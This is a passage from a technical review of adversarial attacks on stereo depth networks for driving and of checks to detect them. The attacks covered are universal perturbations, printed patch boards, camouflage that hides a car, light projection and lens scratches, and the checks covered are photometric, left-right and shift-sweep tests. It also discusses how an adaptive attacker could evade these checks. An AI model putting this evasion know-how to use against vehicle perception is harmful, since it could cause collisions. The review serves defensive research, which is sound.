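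An attack that works with the images in either order can still be caught, because the two wrong disparity maps must also match. To make them match, the attacker would have to penalise disagreement during optimisation or steer both runs towards the same constant disparity. Other tests can detect the resulting flat map more easily, since it shows the road as a wall facing the camera.

### Colours at the declared match

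The photometric check needs only one disparity map. For each left pixel it finds the declared match, takes the difference in colour and flags the pixel if the difference exceeds a threshold:

r(i, j) = | x_L(i, j) − x_R(i, j − d̂) |

Here x_L and x_R are colour values between 0 and 1, and d̂ is the estimated disparity. When d̂ is not a whole number, the program interpolates between neighbouring pixels in the right image.

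Unlike the left-right check, this one comes with a guarantee. Take any wrong match, and let R be its residual in the unperturbed images. Each of the two colour values changes by at most ε, so the residual r under attack stays within 2ε of R:

R − 2ε ≤ r ≤ R + 2ε

The check therefore always flags the wrong match when R − 2ε exceeds the threshold. The limit also holds for residuals averaged over colour channels or a small window, because an average can't change by more than the largest change in any of its terms. Interpolation and clipping to the range from 0 to 1 don't loosen the limit, and rounding to 8-bit values loosens it by at most 0.004.

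With ε = 0.02 and a threshold of 0.05, the attacker can move a residual by 0.04, and wrong matches fall into three groups:

| Wrong match | Residual in clean images | Possible residual under attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky against sky | 0.01 | 0 to 0.05 | Never flagged |
| Faint texture | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 | Depends on the perturbation |
| Strong texture | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.24 | Always flagged |

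The guarantee begins at a clean residual of 0.09, or about 23 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. It also holds against an adaptive attacker, because the derivation uses only the size of the perturbation and assumes nothing about the network. A lower threshold would extend the guarantee to smaller clean residuals, but even a threshold of zero would not cover those below 0.04.

Small depth errors are detectable only where local contrast is strong. For a 3-pixel error to produce a residual of 0.09, brightness must change by about 0.03, or 8 levels, per pixel across all three pixels. The edge of a number plate has enough contrast for this, but a soft shadow on asphalt does not. A 50-pixel error produces little residual if the surface 50 columns away has a similar colour, as it usually does on a road.

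The guarantee therefore covers little of the area that SUPs damage most. Berger and colleagues measured an error of 73% on sky and 17% on cars under AANet's own perturbation pair, so an adaptive attacker would need to change little.

The worst case is too pessimistic for SUPs, for two reasons. First, a SUP is fixed before the scene is known, so its signs can't be set to cancel a particular residual, and on faint texture it should raise about as many residuals as it lowers. Second, on a perfectly blank surface the scene's contribution cancels, leaving a residual of |v_L − v_R| at the declared match. This can reach 0.04, four times the clean residual assumed for sky, so a lower threshold in blank regions might reveal the perturbation. That check would fail if the network's declared matches fall where the two patterns are similar. A defender could then also compute residuals at several arbitrary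 disparities, which should all be small on truly blank, unperturbed sky.

Some attacks are designed to keep the views consistent. *Towards Adversarially Robust and Domain Generalizable Stereo Matching* (Cheng, Healey and Wu, 2021) describes an attack that adds the same amount to both pixels of each true match, which leaves the residual there unchanged. The 2ε limit still applies, because it concerns false matches.

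### Attacking the features directly

Network features are more sensitive than raw colours, and the attack by Wang and colleagues exploits them. It takes the features of both views from one layer of the network and shifts the right features by the true disparity, or by the network's estimate on clean images, so that matching points line up. It then measures their similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. The attacker maximises

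ℓ = ℓ_d + λ · (1 − similarity)

where ℓ_d is the usual disparity loss and λ sets the weight of the feature term. Either one gradient step or repeated steps produce the perturbation.

The table shows the results on KITTI 2015. Each cell gives the mean disparity error in pixels, followed by the D1 error.

| Network | No attack | One step, disparity loss only | One step, feature term added | Repeated, disparity loss only | Repeated, feature term added |
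|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 0.42 (1.11%) | 2.91 (34.36%) | 21.51 (65.41%) | 48.36 (82.77%) | 163.69 (99.47%) |
| DeepPruner | 0.45 (1.13%) | 4.59 (56.76%) | 5.89 (51.62%) | 179.13 (100%) | 179.34 (100%) |
| CREStereo | 0.61 (2.92%) | 1.66 (7.80%) | 1.70 (14.33%) | 26.43 (82.77%) | 84.36 (93.68%) |

The feature term helped most on AANet and on CREStereo under repeated steps. It made little difference to DeepPruner, which the ordinary attack already defeats, and slightly lowered that network's D1 error in the one-step version. The identical 82.77% for AANet and CREStereo may be a copying error. The main paper doesn't state the perturbation size, so its figures can't be combined with the 2ε limit.

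Wang and colleagues also ran the one-step attack with the feature term alone, on three layers of increasing depth. On CREStereo, the D1 error was 18.45% for the shallowest layer, 12.56% for the middle one and 6.04% for the deepest. The shallowest layer also gave the highest D1 error on the other two networks, although AANet's mean error was largest for the middle layer. They attribute this pattern to early mismatches carrying through all the later layers.

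These results suggest that feature disagreement might be usable as an alarm. Wang and colleagues describe two stereo networks, LRCR and PCW-Net, that already compute something similar. Both networks compare the left features with the right features shifted by the current disparity estimate, then use the difference to correct that estimate. A car under attack doesn't know the true match, so it can't measure similarity there, and similarity at the output match may look normal. A detector could instead record the highest similarity that each pixel reaches at any candidate disparity. On a textured surface in a clean pair, one disparity should have clearly higher similarity than the others. If an attack has lowered similarity at the true match without creating an equally good false match, this peak should be lower or flatter, though this appears not to have been tested.

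The size of the drop in similarity is a poor measure of how much a perturbation harms the depth estimate. A direct attack on AANet's shallow features lowered average similarity by 10%, and even the one-step version made 28% of pixels badly wrong. Perturbations made with an image classifier lowered CREStereo's similarity by 15%, yet its D1 error reached only about 5%. A defender would need a separate threshold for each network, because one that caught the attack on AANet could also flag many nearly harmless perturbations on CREStereo.

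An adaptive attacker could change the feature term to reward similarity at the false match while still maximising disparity error. DeepPruner's error reaches 100% without any feature term, which suggests that the attacker may be able to give up a lot of disparity error in exchange for that similarity. Using features from shallow layers would limit how much similarity the attacker could create. In the first convolutional layer, a perturbation can change a feature by at most ε times the sum of the absolute filter weights, a limit analogous to the photometric one. For deeper layers, the limits multiply from layer to layer and soon become too loose to use.

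### Disagreement without an attack

Both checks also flag ordinary images, most regularly because of occlusion. If a car with a disparity of 40 pixels is in front of a background with a disparity of 4, the right camera can't see a strip of background 36 pixels wide. This strip lies just left of the car in the left image. Even if the network fills in the correct disparity of 4, the declared match lands on the car, where the right map gives 40. The left-right check flags these pixels, and the photometric check probably does too. The defender can predict such strips from the disparity map, since each lies beside a depth edge and is as wide as the jump in disparity. Ignoring them lowers the false alarm rate but leaves a few narrow areas where the checks can't detect an attack.

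Reflections cause both false alarms and missed errors. A highlight on a car's bodywork moves as the viewpoint changes, so the colours at a correct match differ and the photometric check raises a false alarm. A still puddle can show a mirror image of a building that matches consistently between the two views but appears well below the road surface, so both checks pass the wrong depth.

Unequal exposure affects the photometric check across the whole image. If one camera records the scene 10% brighter, a surface with a value of 0.60 in one view has 0.66 in the other, and the residual of 0.06 exceeds a threshold of 0.05. The usual remedy is to subtract the average brightness of a small window from each pixel before comparing. This makes the check less secure, because the attacker can now lower the window average while raising the pixel. Each view's centred value can change by nearly 2ε, and the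 residual by nearly 4ε. At ε = 0.02, the guarantee then covers only unperturbed residuals above 0.13, instead of those above 0.09.

*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on bad conditions. It applies 20 kinds of corruption to Spring, a set of rendered stereo videos, and compares each network's output on the corrupted images with its output on the clean ones. The figures therefore measure how far the estimates move, not their error against true depth or the disagreement between views. The table gives the average movement in pixels for RAFT-Stereo and GANet, an older convolutional network, both trained on synthetic scenes.

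| Condition | Effect on the two views | RAFT-Stereo | GANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Same shift in both | 2.13 | 2.11 |
| Low contrast | Same reduction in both | 2.62 | 3.94 |
| Fog | Depends on distance, consistent across views | 1.57 | 9.68 |
| Frost | Different pattern on each camera | 18.84 | 11.20 |
| Gaussian noise | Drawn separately for each image | 20.44 | 33.35 |
| Snow | Same flakes, placed in the 3D scene | 51.30 | 17.24 |
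| Rain | Same drops, placed in the 3D scene | 79.42 | 26.50 |

Across all 20 corruptions and six trained models, the median share of pixels whose disparity changed by more than 1 pixel ranged from 37% to 56%. A detector that treats any large change in disparity as an attack would therefore raise false alarms in storms. The left-right check could raise fewer, because the left and right disparity maps still agree if they change together, but these results don't measure how often that happens.

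The Gaussian noise used by Oei and colleagues has a standard deviation of 0.115 in each view, so the difference between two correctly matched pixels has a standard deviation of 0.163. About three quarters of correct matches would therefore exceed a photometric threshold of 0.05 in any one colour channel. Raising the threshold to about 0.42 would reduce that share to 1%, but the guarantee would then cover only matches whose pixels differ at least as much as black and mid-grey. Their frost should also cause false alarms, since a pattern on one lens has no counterpart on the other. Like a SUP, frost stays in place from frame to frame, so requiring the alarm to persist wouldn't distinguish frost from a SUP.

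Low contrast and fog have the opposite effect and make the check miss attacks. The contrast corruption shrinks all differences to 16% of their original size, which turns a clean residual of 0.20 into 0.03. Haze forms between the scene and the camera, so it doesn't weaken a perturbation on the lens. In the fog formula that Oei and colleagues use, contrast falls by a factor of 20 over the visibility range. If visibility is 45 metres and both points of a wrong match are equally distant, a residual that would be 0.20 without fog drops below the guaranteed 0.09 at about 12 metres. RAFT-Stereo changed little in their simulated fog, so a car could keep getting good depth estimates after its photometric check had lost most of its ability to detect attacks.

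Rain and snow are harder to classify. A drop close to the cameras is a real object with a large disparity, so a network that outputs that disparity is not entirely wrong. When Oei and colleagues excluded rain pixels from their scores for optical flow networks, the scores changed by at most 5%, which means that the rain had also altered the estimates for the background. Optical flow is a different task, but if stereo networks behave similarly, the checks would raise false alarms across much of the image.

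The false alarm rate of the left-right check under all 20 corruptions would be easy to measure because the stereo evaluation by Oei and colleagues already produces disparity maps for both cameras, 1,000 per camera under each corruption. The comparison would have to use the full maps, since the results that researchers upload to the benchmark keep only 0.05% of the data, too little to look up each declared match.

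## Printed patches, painted vehicles and scratched lenses

A SUP adds different values to the left and right images, so matching points look different in the two images. A pattern printed on a board or painted on a car does not cause this mismatch, because both cameras photograph the same object and its colours agree at the true match. The image pair records the street accurately, and only the disparity map is wrong.

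This removes most of the signal that the photometric check relies on. The check's guarantee covers only wrong matches whose colours differ in unperturbed images, and the designer of a printed surface controls that difference. None of the studies of these attacks ran the photometric or the left-right check, so the predictions below about either check are calculations or inferences.

### Why a repeating pattern misleads stereo matching

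If a pattern repeats every s pixels along a row, a match that is off by one whole period looks as good as the true one. Xing and colleagues write this as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s)

where C is the matching cost of disparity d at pixel x and n is any whole number. Take a board with a true disparity of 60 pixels and a pattern that repeats every 20. Disparities of 40, 20 and 0 fit as well as 60 does. With KITTI's cameras at full width, the true match puts the board at 6.5 metres, while the false ones put it at 9.7 metres, 19.4 metres and infinity. Fences, shutters and tiled façades cause the same ambiguity without any attacker.

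Inside the board, a match that is off by a whole number of periods leaves a photometric residual near zero. But the network outputs a weighted average of disparities, which may fall between matches. For example, equal weight on disparities of 40 and 60 gives 50, which is half a period off, so dark parts of the pattern line up with light parts and the residual is large.

The edge of the board gives more dependable evidence. Suppose the board fills columns 300 to 479 of the left image, and its true match is columns 240 to 419 of the right one. A false disparity of 40 matches it to columns 260 to 439, and the last 20 of those show whatever stands behind the board. The mismatched strip is as wide as the disparity error, so a false disparity of 0 would mismatch 60 of the board's 180 columns.

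### Printed boards

Xing and colleagues designed DepthVanish, a patch meant to make a nearby board appear infinitely far away. The board measures 0.89 by 1.26 metres, the area of nine A3 sheets. In a preliminary test, RAFT-Stereo estimated that a board 7 metres away was at 7.1 metres when its pattern was repeated without gaps. Adding gaps between the repeated elements in both directions raised the estimate to 14.1 metres. The full attack optimises the pattern and the gaps together.

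On KITTI scenes with the board at 5 metres, D1 error reached 55.30% on PSMNet, 97.07% on DeepPruner and 92.38% on STTR. These figures use a stricter version of D1 that counts only pixels placed much too far away. On RAFT-Stereo, the mean disparity error was 66 pixels. The true disparity at 5 metres is about 78 pixels, so if the estimate were 66 pixels too low across the whole board, the board would appear about 33 metres away.

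The photometric check should detect an error this large. The board is 128 or 181 pixels wide at that distance, depending on its orientation, so a 66-pixel error would match between a third and a half of its columns to the background. The check should flag most of those columns unless the background has similar colours.

The older digital perturbations do not work as patches. When they were pasted into KITTI scenes, D1 error stayed below 9% on all five networks for the SUP and below 6% for the image-specific pattern of Wong and colleagues. A printed SUP also failed to mislead RAFT-Stereo or an Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera. Xing and colleagues explain that repetition alone creates too little ambiguity within a small patch. Another likely reason is that a board can't show each camera a different pattern, as a SUP requires. Success at detecting SUPs may therefore be weak evidence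 that a detector will catch printed objects, and vice versa.

The evidence that DepthVanish works in physical tests is more limited. Xing and colleagues photographed the printed board with a phone that they moved 30 centimetres between shots. The errors were smaller than in the digital tests, which they attributed to changing light and imprecise photography. The RealSense camera also placed the board too far away, even when they rotated the board, but they show this only in depth images and report no error values.

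PatchHunter, the attack in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, searches combinations of ordinary visual features, such as stripes, holes and colours, instead of optimising individual pixels. Its patches cover 9.4% of the image. Across nine networks on KITTI, the D1 error inside the patch ranged from 62.0% on Unimatch to 89.6% on Mocha. Monster, which combines stereo matching with single-image depth estimation much as FoundationStereo does, was still vulnerable, with an error of 74.8%.

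These patterns also transfer well between networks. Making a patch on one of nine networks and using it on another gives 72 combinations. Patches optimised pixel by pixel caused less than 10% D1 error in 85% to 100% of these combinations, depending on which stage of the network they targeted. PatchHunter's patterns always caused at least 10% error, and caused more than 50% in three-fifths of the combinations.

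The paper attributes this success to dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges, and says all the patterns share these traits. But in its own list, only five of the nine patterns have all three. The most damaging pattern, the one for Mocha, has no holes, so a detector that requires all three traits would miss it.

In PatchHunter's road test, a small unmanned vehicle with cameras 0.3 metres apart drove towards two printed boards. The table gives the D1 error inside each board.

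| Distance | PatchHunter | Pixel-optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 m | 90.7% | 44.3% |
| 4 to 6 m | 67.2% | 7.2% |
| 6 to 8 m | 37.3% | 3.9% |
| 8 to 10 m | 22.3% | 8.2% |

PatchHunter's error was 70.2% in normal daylight, but about 41% in direct noon sun and 43% in shade. The vehicle had no laser scanner, so the team measured error against the network's own estimate from images in which they had covered the boards with flat colours. The effect also fades quickly with distance. A car braking hard from 50 kilometres an hour needs about 14 metres to stop, so an error that becomes severe only within 6 metres comes too late to cause a collision at that speed. It could still matter to a delivery robot or a parking car.

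### A car that takes on the depth of its background

A flat board works best when viewed from the front. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) instead covered a whole car with an optimised camouflage texture. They designed their "merging attack" to give each part of the car the depth of the scenery around it, so that even its outline disappears from the depth map. They made the texture with KITTI images and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, at distances of 3 to 30 metres and from all sides.

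They measured the hiding error, the share of the car's pixels whose depth clearly differs from that of the surroundings. A low value means the car has vanished from the depth estimates. They also fed the estimates into Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and counted collisions with the car.

| Network | Hiding error, plain car | Hiding error, camouflaged car | Collision rate, camouflaged car |
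|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 63.1% | 5.8% | 74% |
| GA-Net | 64.1% | 6.9% | 69% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 78.6% | 8.2% | 62% |
| CREStereo | 67.7% | 7.1% | 70% |
| AnyStereo | 57.2% | 5.6% | 76% |

The plain car caused no collisions, and two earlier flat patches caused them in 4% to 17% of runs. CREStereo withstood one-step image perturbations far better than AANet did, but the camouflage hid the car from it almost as completely as from PSMNet. Resistance to faint perturbations evidently doesn't protect against strong patterns on real surfaces.

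On RAFT-Stereo, the hiding error fell by 70 percentage points, yet Zhao and colleagues report that the texture changed the estimated depth of only 57% of the car's pixels. These figures are hard to reconcile. The estimated depth of the surroundings may also have changed, which would help the car blend in.

The physical test used a 1:30 model car, about 15 centimetres long if based on a typical saloon, and 300 stereo pairs taken with two phones. The hiding error fell from between 40% and 56% to below 10% across different times of day, viewing angles and distances. The texture therefore survives printing and real light, but the test didn't cover a full-size painted car in traffic.

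A second version of the texture makes the car appear closer than it is, so that the vehicle behind brakes suddenly. It altered the estimated depth of 41% to 46% of the car's pixels.

The camouflaged car should leave photometric evidence even though it disappears cleanly from the depth map. Suppose it is 1.8 metres wide and stands 10 metres away, in front of a background at 40 metres. Its true disparity is 39 pixels, the background's is 10, and the car fills about 130 columns. If the network gives the car a disparity of 10, that disparity pairs the car's rightmost 29 columns with background in the other image, and pairs the 29 columns of occluded background just left of the car with the car's paint.

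Every foreground object creates an occluded strip, so a sensible check ignores colour mismatches beside a depth edge. But a hidden car has no depth edge in the disparity map, so two mismatched strips would be detectable in what the map shows as continuous background, unless the paint resembles the scenery. The same signal would also catch ordinary failures where the network misses a real obstacle, which would be useful to a planner too.

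All three printed patterns are universal, meaning that one fixed design works in many scenes. The PatchHunter search used 200 KITTI scenes and the evaluation used 200 others. The camouflage transferred from KITTI images to a simulator, and Xing and colleagues used patches made on KITTI against the RealSense without adapting them. But each pattern mainly changes the depth of the surface that carries it, so its reach is narrower than a SUP's. A score averaged over the whole frame could easily miss a board that covers a tenth of the image.

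### Printed patterns in the mirrored run

The left-right check detects an attack only if the mirrored run produces different disparities. A grid or chessboard looks almost the same in a mirror, so it should cause errors in both runs, with the same set of possible false disparities. The check would flag only the places where the two runs produce different disparities from that set.

Some results for PatchHunter indirectly measure how much mirroring matters. The team filled each block of a pattern with a black-to-white gradient and varied only the gradient's direction. Mirroring turns a rightward gradient into a leftward one, so the errors for these two directions approximate the errors in the normal and mirrored runs. The last column gives the error for a downward gradient, which mirroring doesn't change.

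| Network | D1 error, gradient to the right | D1 error, gradient to the left | D1 error, gradient downwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastACVNet | 23.3% | 43.6% | 72.2% |
| Unimatch | 48.6% | 29.5% | 0.6% |
| StereoBase | 22.1% | 2.7% | 71.5% |
| Mocha | 19.6% | 18.5% | 70.1% |

On StereoBase, the mirrored run would correct nearly all the errors that a rightward gradient causes, and the left-right check would flag most of them. On Mocha, the two runs would be wrong about equally often, though not necessarily at the same pixels or by the same amount. Of the three gradients, the downward one does the most damage on every network except Unimatch, and the mirrored run offers no protection against it beyond chance disagreement. The camouflage texture is less symmetrical than a grid, so mirroring might weaken it more, but Zhao and colleagues did not test a mirrored version.

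### Light and scratches at the camera

Other physical attacks target the cameras themselves and can also make the two views differ. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2022) shone light into both lenses of a stereo camera. The light left bright artefacts in the two images, and the depth estimation matched them as if they were an object. An earlier version of the paper (2021) reports successful attacks on two commercial stereo cameras and a DJI drone, from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day. The false obstacles appeared 0.5 to 16 metres away, which covers the whole range of the drone's obstacle avoidance. In flight, the attack could make the drone stop suddenly or drift away, even though the drone combined several sensors.

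The view-agreement checks might miss this attack. If both artefacts are bright enough to saturate the sensor, the predicted disparity matches white pixels to white pixels and leaves no residual. The mirrored pair contains the same two artefacts, so the left and right disparity maps could also agree.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* describes the projected light as asymmetric and the false matches as violating the epipolar constraint, which requires true matches in a rectified pair to lie on the same row. If so, a defender could compare the shapes and vertical positions of bright spots in the two views. The paper also describes DoubleStar as reliable only in low light, which is hard to reconcile with its daytime range of 8 metres.

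The university's news site, MSUToday (2022), names lens hoods as a countermeasure because they block some of the light. A hood shades a lens from light that arrives at an angle, so it would do little against a source inside the camera's field of view.

An attacker who damages a lens does not have to stay nearby for the attack to work. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied small scratches on a lens or its transparent cover. When a headlight or a bright reflection shines through the scratch, a streak appears in the image and shifts the estimated depth. Without such a light, the scratch has almost no effect. In road tests with the target car's lights off, the estimated distance changed by an average of 0.1% for one model and 1.6% for another.

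Most of this work concerns depth estimation from a single camera, but one experiment used a commercial Intel RealSense stereo camera. He and colleagues recorded a scene with clean glass over both lenses, then replaced one glass with a scratched one. In the region of the resulting streak, the camera measured a continuous surface about 2 metres away, although the true distance was 21 metres. The error occurred even though the other lens still had clean glass, and if the camera runs its own consistency check, the check did not reject the false surface. This single demonstration in one scene shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

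The scratched lens should be the easiest attack in this section for a photometric check to detect. The streak appears in only one image, so whatever the estimated disparity, a streak pixel is unlikely to be matched with an equally bright pixel in the other image. The check would have to compare raw brightness, since subtracting a local average could remove part of the signal. Ordinary flare from a dirty lens would also trigger it, but depth there may also be too unreliable for planning.

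Averaging many frames to find a fixed pattern might work against a SUP, but it would probably miss the scratch, because the streak moves with the light source and disappears when the light does. The scratch itself is fixed, though, and the attack is partly universal. On single-camera models, scratches optimised on one group of scenes kept between 24% and 92% of their effect on other scenes and vehicles with similar viewing geometry.

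### The defences that these studies tested

The defences that these studies measured either retrain the network or clean the image before the network receives it, and none of them is a detector. The DepthVanish and camouflage studies do not evaluate any defences.

The main defence against PatchHunter was data augmentation. The team retrained three networks on KITTI images containing random patches. These patches all had dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp edges, but their other features varied. The team then searched for new patterns to attack the retrained networks. The table gives D1 errors after retraining.

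| Pattern in the image | PSMNet | RAFT-Stereo | Mocha |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Found before retraining | 1.9% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Found after retraining | 33.7% | 30.8% | 28.5% |

Before retraining, the patterns found for these networks had caused errors of 84% to 90%. Augmentation made the known patterns harmless and cut the damage from new ones by more than half, but the new patterns still corrupted about 30% of pixels. The new pattern for PSMNet was a chessboard with sparse holes, which the training patches had not included. Berger and colleagues found similar results when they retrained networks on known SUPs and then generated new SUPs.

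Adversarial training on pixel-optimised patches did worse. It left PSMNet and RAFT-Stereo producing unusable depth maps. Mocha stayed accurate on clean images, but the old PatchHunter patterns still caused errors in its depth estimates. Training directly against PatchHunter would require a search of hundreds of steps for every batch of images, which the team considered too slow. They suggest laser scanners as an independent reference but did not test them. A hand-designed matcher may be an unreliable reference against this attack, because one PatchHunter pattern also distorted the output of three such algorithms.

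He et al. tested defences only on md4all, a single-camera depth model, so their results may not carry over to stereo. At night, a scratch designed to make cars look farther away increased the estimated distance by 23.0%. Two programs that remove lens flare reduced this to 21.5% and 19.6%. They worked better by day, leaving 30% to 45% of the shift. The program that worked better at night also erased real headlights. The two programs increased processing time from 15 milliseconds a frame to about 50 and 170.

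General image enhancement was no more dependable. Four methods left between 15.9% and 22.6% of the same night-time shift. One of them, which increases local contrast, strengthened the opposite attack, making the estimated distance 37.8% too short instead of 32.4%.

Retraining on random scratches barely helped against an attacker who designed a new scratch for the retrained model. The night-time shifts were 20.2% farther and 33.5% closer, compared with 23.0% and 32.4% for the original model. Retraining also raised the error on clean night images from 13.9% to 19.8%.

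He and colleagues conclude that an effective defence probably has to inspect the optical path instead of the depth output. Unlike a single camera, a stereo camera has a second view of the same scene for comparison. A bright streak in only one view suggests a damaged or dirty lens, although reflections from wet roads and car bodies can also differ between the views. A longer drive should help distinguish the two causes, because a scratch keeps producing streaks in the same camera while reflections affect both.

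## Shifting the images and watching the disparity

A defender can also change the stereo pair in a way that has a known correct effect, then see whether the network produces it. Moving the whole right image k pixels to the left adds k to every true disparity. If f is the network, x_L and x_R are the two images and x_R^k is the shifted right image, a sound disparity map satisfies

f(x_L, x_R^k) = f(x_L, x_R) + k

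If shifting one image by 2 pixels raises a pixel's disparity by 2, that disparity probably comes from a real correspondence between the views. If the disparity rises by 9 or doesn't change, the match is doubtful.

### The disparity plane sweep

Lee, Ka and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Stereo-Confidence Out of the End-to-End Stereo-Matching Network*, turned this rule into a confidence score for each pixel. Their method runs the network five times, with the right image shifted by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 pixels. The unshifted run gives the disparity d₀, and the ideal profile is the straight line d₀ + k. The unreliability U is the average distance between this line and the disparities d_k from the four shifted runs:

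U = ¼ Σ | d₀ + k − d_k |

The confidence is 2^(−U), so it is 1 when U is zero and halves with each additional pixel of U. The table shows the calculation for two invented pixels, both with an unshifted disparity of 30.

| Shift | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | U | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal profile | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
| Pixel on a number plate | 28.1 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
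| Pixel on a blank wall | 31.0 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 2.75 | 0.15 |

A pixel that ignored the shifts and stayed at 30 throughout would have an unreliability of 1.5 and a confidence of 0.35.

The method needs no training and no access to the network's internals. Lee and colleagues point out that makers of safety-critical systems keep their designs secret, partly because of attacks like those of Wong and colleagues. However, Lee and colleagues used only ordinary stereo pairs in their own tests.

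They tested seven networks on four datasets. To score a confidence method, they started with the most confident pixels, gradually added the rest, and tracked the share of included pixels with a disparity error above 3 pixels. The score is the average of that share over all cut-offs, so lower is better. For RAFT-Stereo on KITTI 2012, the sweep scored 0.47%. A trained confidence network that uses the left image and the disparity map scored 0.78%, and a version that also uses the cost volume scored 0.39%. A perfect ordering would have scored 0.08%, which implies that a random one would have scored up to about 4%. The sweep also beat CCNN, a trained network that judges a single disparity map, in 23 of the 28 combinations of network and dataset.

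On one graphics card, a single run of RAFT-Stereo on a full-size KITTI pair took 0.58 seconds, and the five-run sweep took 1.51 seconds. Using only two runs cut the time to 0.65 seconds but worsened the score to 0.79%.

Distant scenery poses a problem because disparity can't fall below zero. *A Large Dataset to Train Convolutional Networks* (2015) notes that horizontal shifts lead to negative disparities or move infinity towards the camera. For a distant hill with a disparity of 0.5, the ideal profile starts at −1.5, but the network can't output less than 0, so even a correct match gets a confidence of only about 0.71. If a SUP raises that disparity to 50, the limit no longer matters, and the attacked pixel could score higher than the clean one. Using only positive shifts avoids the limit, but the network then receives scenes in which even the horizon has a disparity of 1 or 2 pixels.

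### Doubtful matches and attacked ones

A low confidence score indicates that a match is doubtful, but not why. Lee and colleagues found distorted profiles at occlusion boundaries and on repeated patterns, blank surfaces and shiny surfaces, all without an attacker. A printed board with a repeating pattern might score low, but a picket fence might too.

This hardly matters for a pixel detector. But a frame detector would have to detect that far more pixels than usual score low, and bad weather may also cause that. In simulated rain, the sweep's score on RAFT-Stereo was 2.24%, compared with 0.45% on the same dataset's standard scenes. Much of that increase comes from the disparity maps, since the score of a perfect ordering also rose, from 0.06% to 0.63%.

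*On the confidence of stereo matching in a deep-learning era* (Poggi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than ten years of stereo confidence methods, from hand-designed measures to trained networks. A limited search found no stereo confidence method that anyone had tested on adversarial inputs.

Some methods use the probabilities that a network assigns to the candidate disparities. *Learning Stereo Matchability in Disparity Regression Networks* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2020) measures how spread out these probabilities are by their entropy, −Σ P(d) · log P(d). The entropy is 0 if one disparity has all the probability, 0.69 if two share it equally, and 5.26 if 192 do. An attack that spreads the probability should raise the entropy, but one that creates a single sharp false match would not. For semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel by object type, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks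 in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reports that output entropy behaves differently on clean and attacked images and can be used to detect attacks. The same might be true of stereo networks, but an adaptive attacker could add a term to the attack's objective that rewards low entropy.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Disparity Uncertainty for Robust and Efficient Stereo Matching* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) separates data uncertainty, which is the variance of the predicted disparity distribution, from model uncertainty, which is high where the training set contained few similar features. A SUP that pushes features away from those seen in training should raise model uncertainty even if the predicted distribution is sharp, but unfamiliar weather should raise it too.

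The estimated uncertainty can also be small where the error is large, which is the more dangerous failure. Cai and colleagues mark such regions in ordinary driving scenes. Since this happens without an attack, an attacker who optimises for it can probably make it happen more often.

### Averaging features from shifted copies

Small shifts can also repair some of the damage. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, apply them to PSMNet before it compares the views:

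1. Make copies of each image, shifted by every whole number of pixels from −d to d, both horizontally and vertically.
2. Run the feature extractor on every copy.
3. Shift the resulting features back so that they line up with the original image.
4. Average them, build the cost volume from the averages and run the rest of the network once.

With d = 1 this takes 9 feature passes per view. With d = 2 it takes 25 per view, or 50 for the pair.

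The method relies on networks computing features on a coarse grid. PSMNet's grid has one position for every 4 pixels in each direction, so a one-pixel shift changes how the image falls on it. Real structure should produce similar features after realignment, while the effect of a finely tuned perturbation should vary between shifted copies and partly cancel when averaged. If the effects in 25 copies were uncorrelated, averaging would reduce them to a fifth of their size. Lao and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.09 to 0.41 between these effects in the layers of an image classifier. At those values, averaging would leave roughly a third to two thirds of the perturbation's effect.

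The stereo tests used Wong and colleagues' image-specific attacks and KITTI benchmark. The table gives PSMNet's errors without the defence and with it at d = 2.

| Attack | Size (ε) | D1 error without | D1 error with | Mean error without | Mean error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.02 | 97.33% | 94.61% | 14.83 px | 9.22 px |
| One step | 0.01 | 90.49% | 84.49% | 8.49 px | 6.13 px |
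| One step | 0.005 | 74.71% | 66.74% | 5.05 px | 4.19 px |
| One step | 0.002 | 38.12% | 31.18% | 3.01 px | 2.73 px |
| Repeated | 0.02 | 99.99% | 96.14% | 161.70 px | 77.59 px |
| Repeated | 0.01 | 98.64% | 89.24% | 131.66 px | 44.77 px |
| Repeated | 0.005 | 85.31% | 71.09% | 63.97 px | 17.98 px |
| Repeated | 0.002 | 39.24% | 28.44% | 6.83 px | 3.76 px |

Lao and colleagues emphasise that their method reduces mean error by 72% against the repeated attack at ε = 0.005, but 71% of the pixels are still badly wrong, so a car could not use the repaired map. Their baseline of averaging over random noise did better against the repeated attack at the two smallest perturbation sizes, with D1 errors of 69.85% and 25.01%.

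The paper reports no tests of the stereo defence against universal perturbations or an adaptive attacker, and no stereo errors on clean pairs. In most tests on image classifiers, the defence changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, sometimes up and sometimes down. It also kept some of its benefit against an adaptive attacker who could compute gradients through every shifted copy. On the CIFAR-10 image set, one classifier's accuracy under a 100-step attack was 46.4% without the defence, 55.2% with it, and 52.4% when the attacker adapted.

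Lao and colleagues also count the attacker's computing requirements as a protection, because an adaptive attack on a single small image needed 10.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.35. This would hardly stop someone making a SUP, who works offline over thousands of stereo pairs and could use a few random shifts for each pair instead of all 25.

### Turning the repair into an alarm

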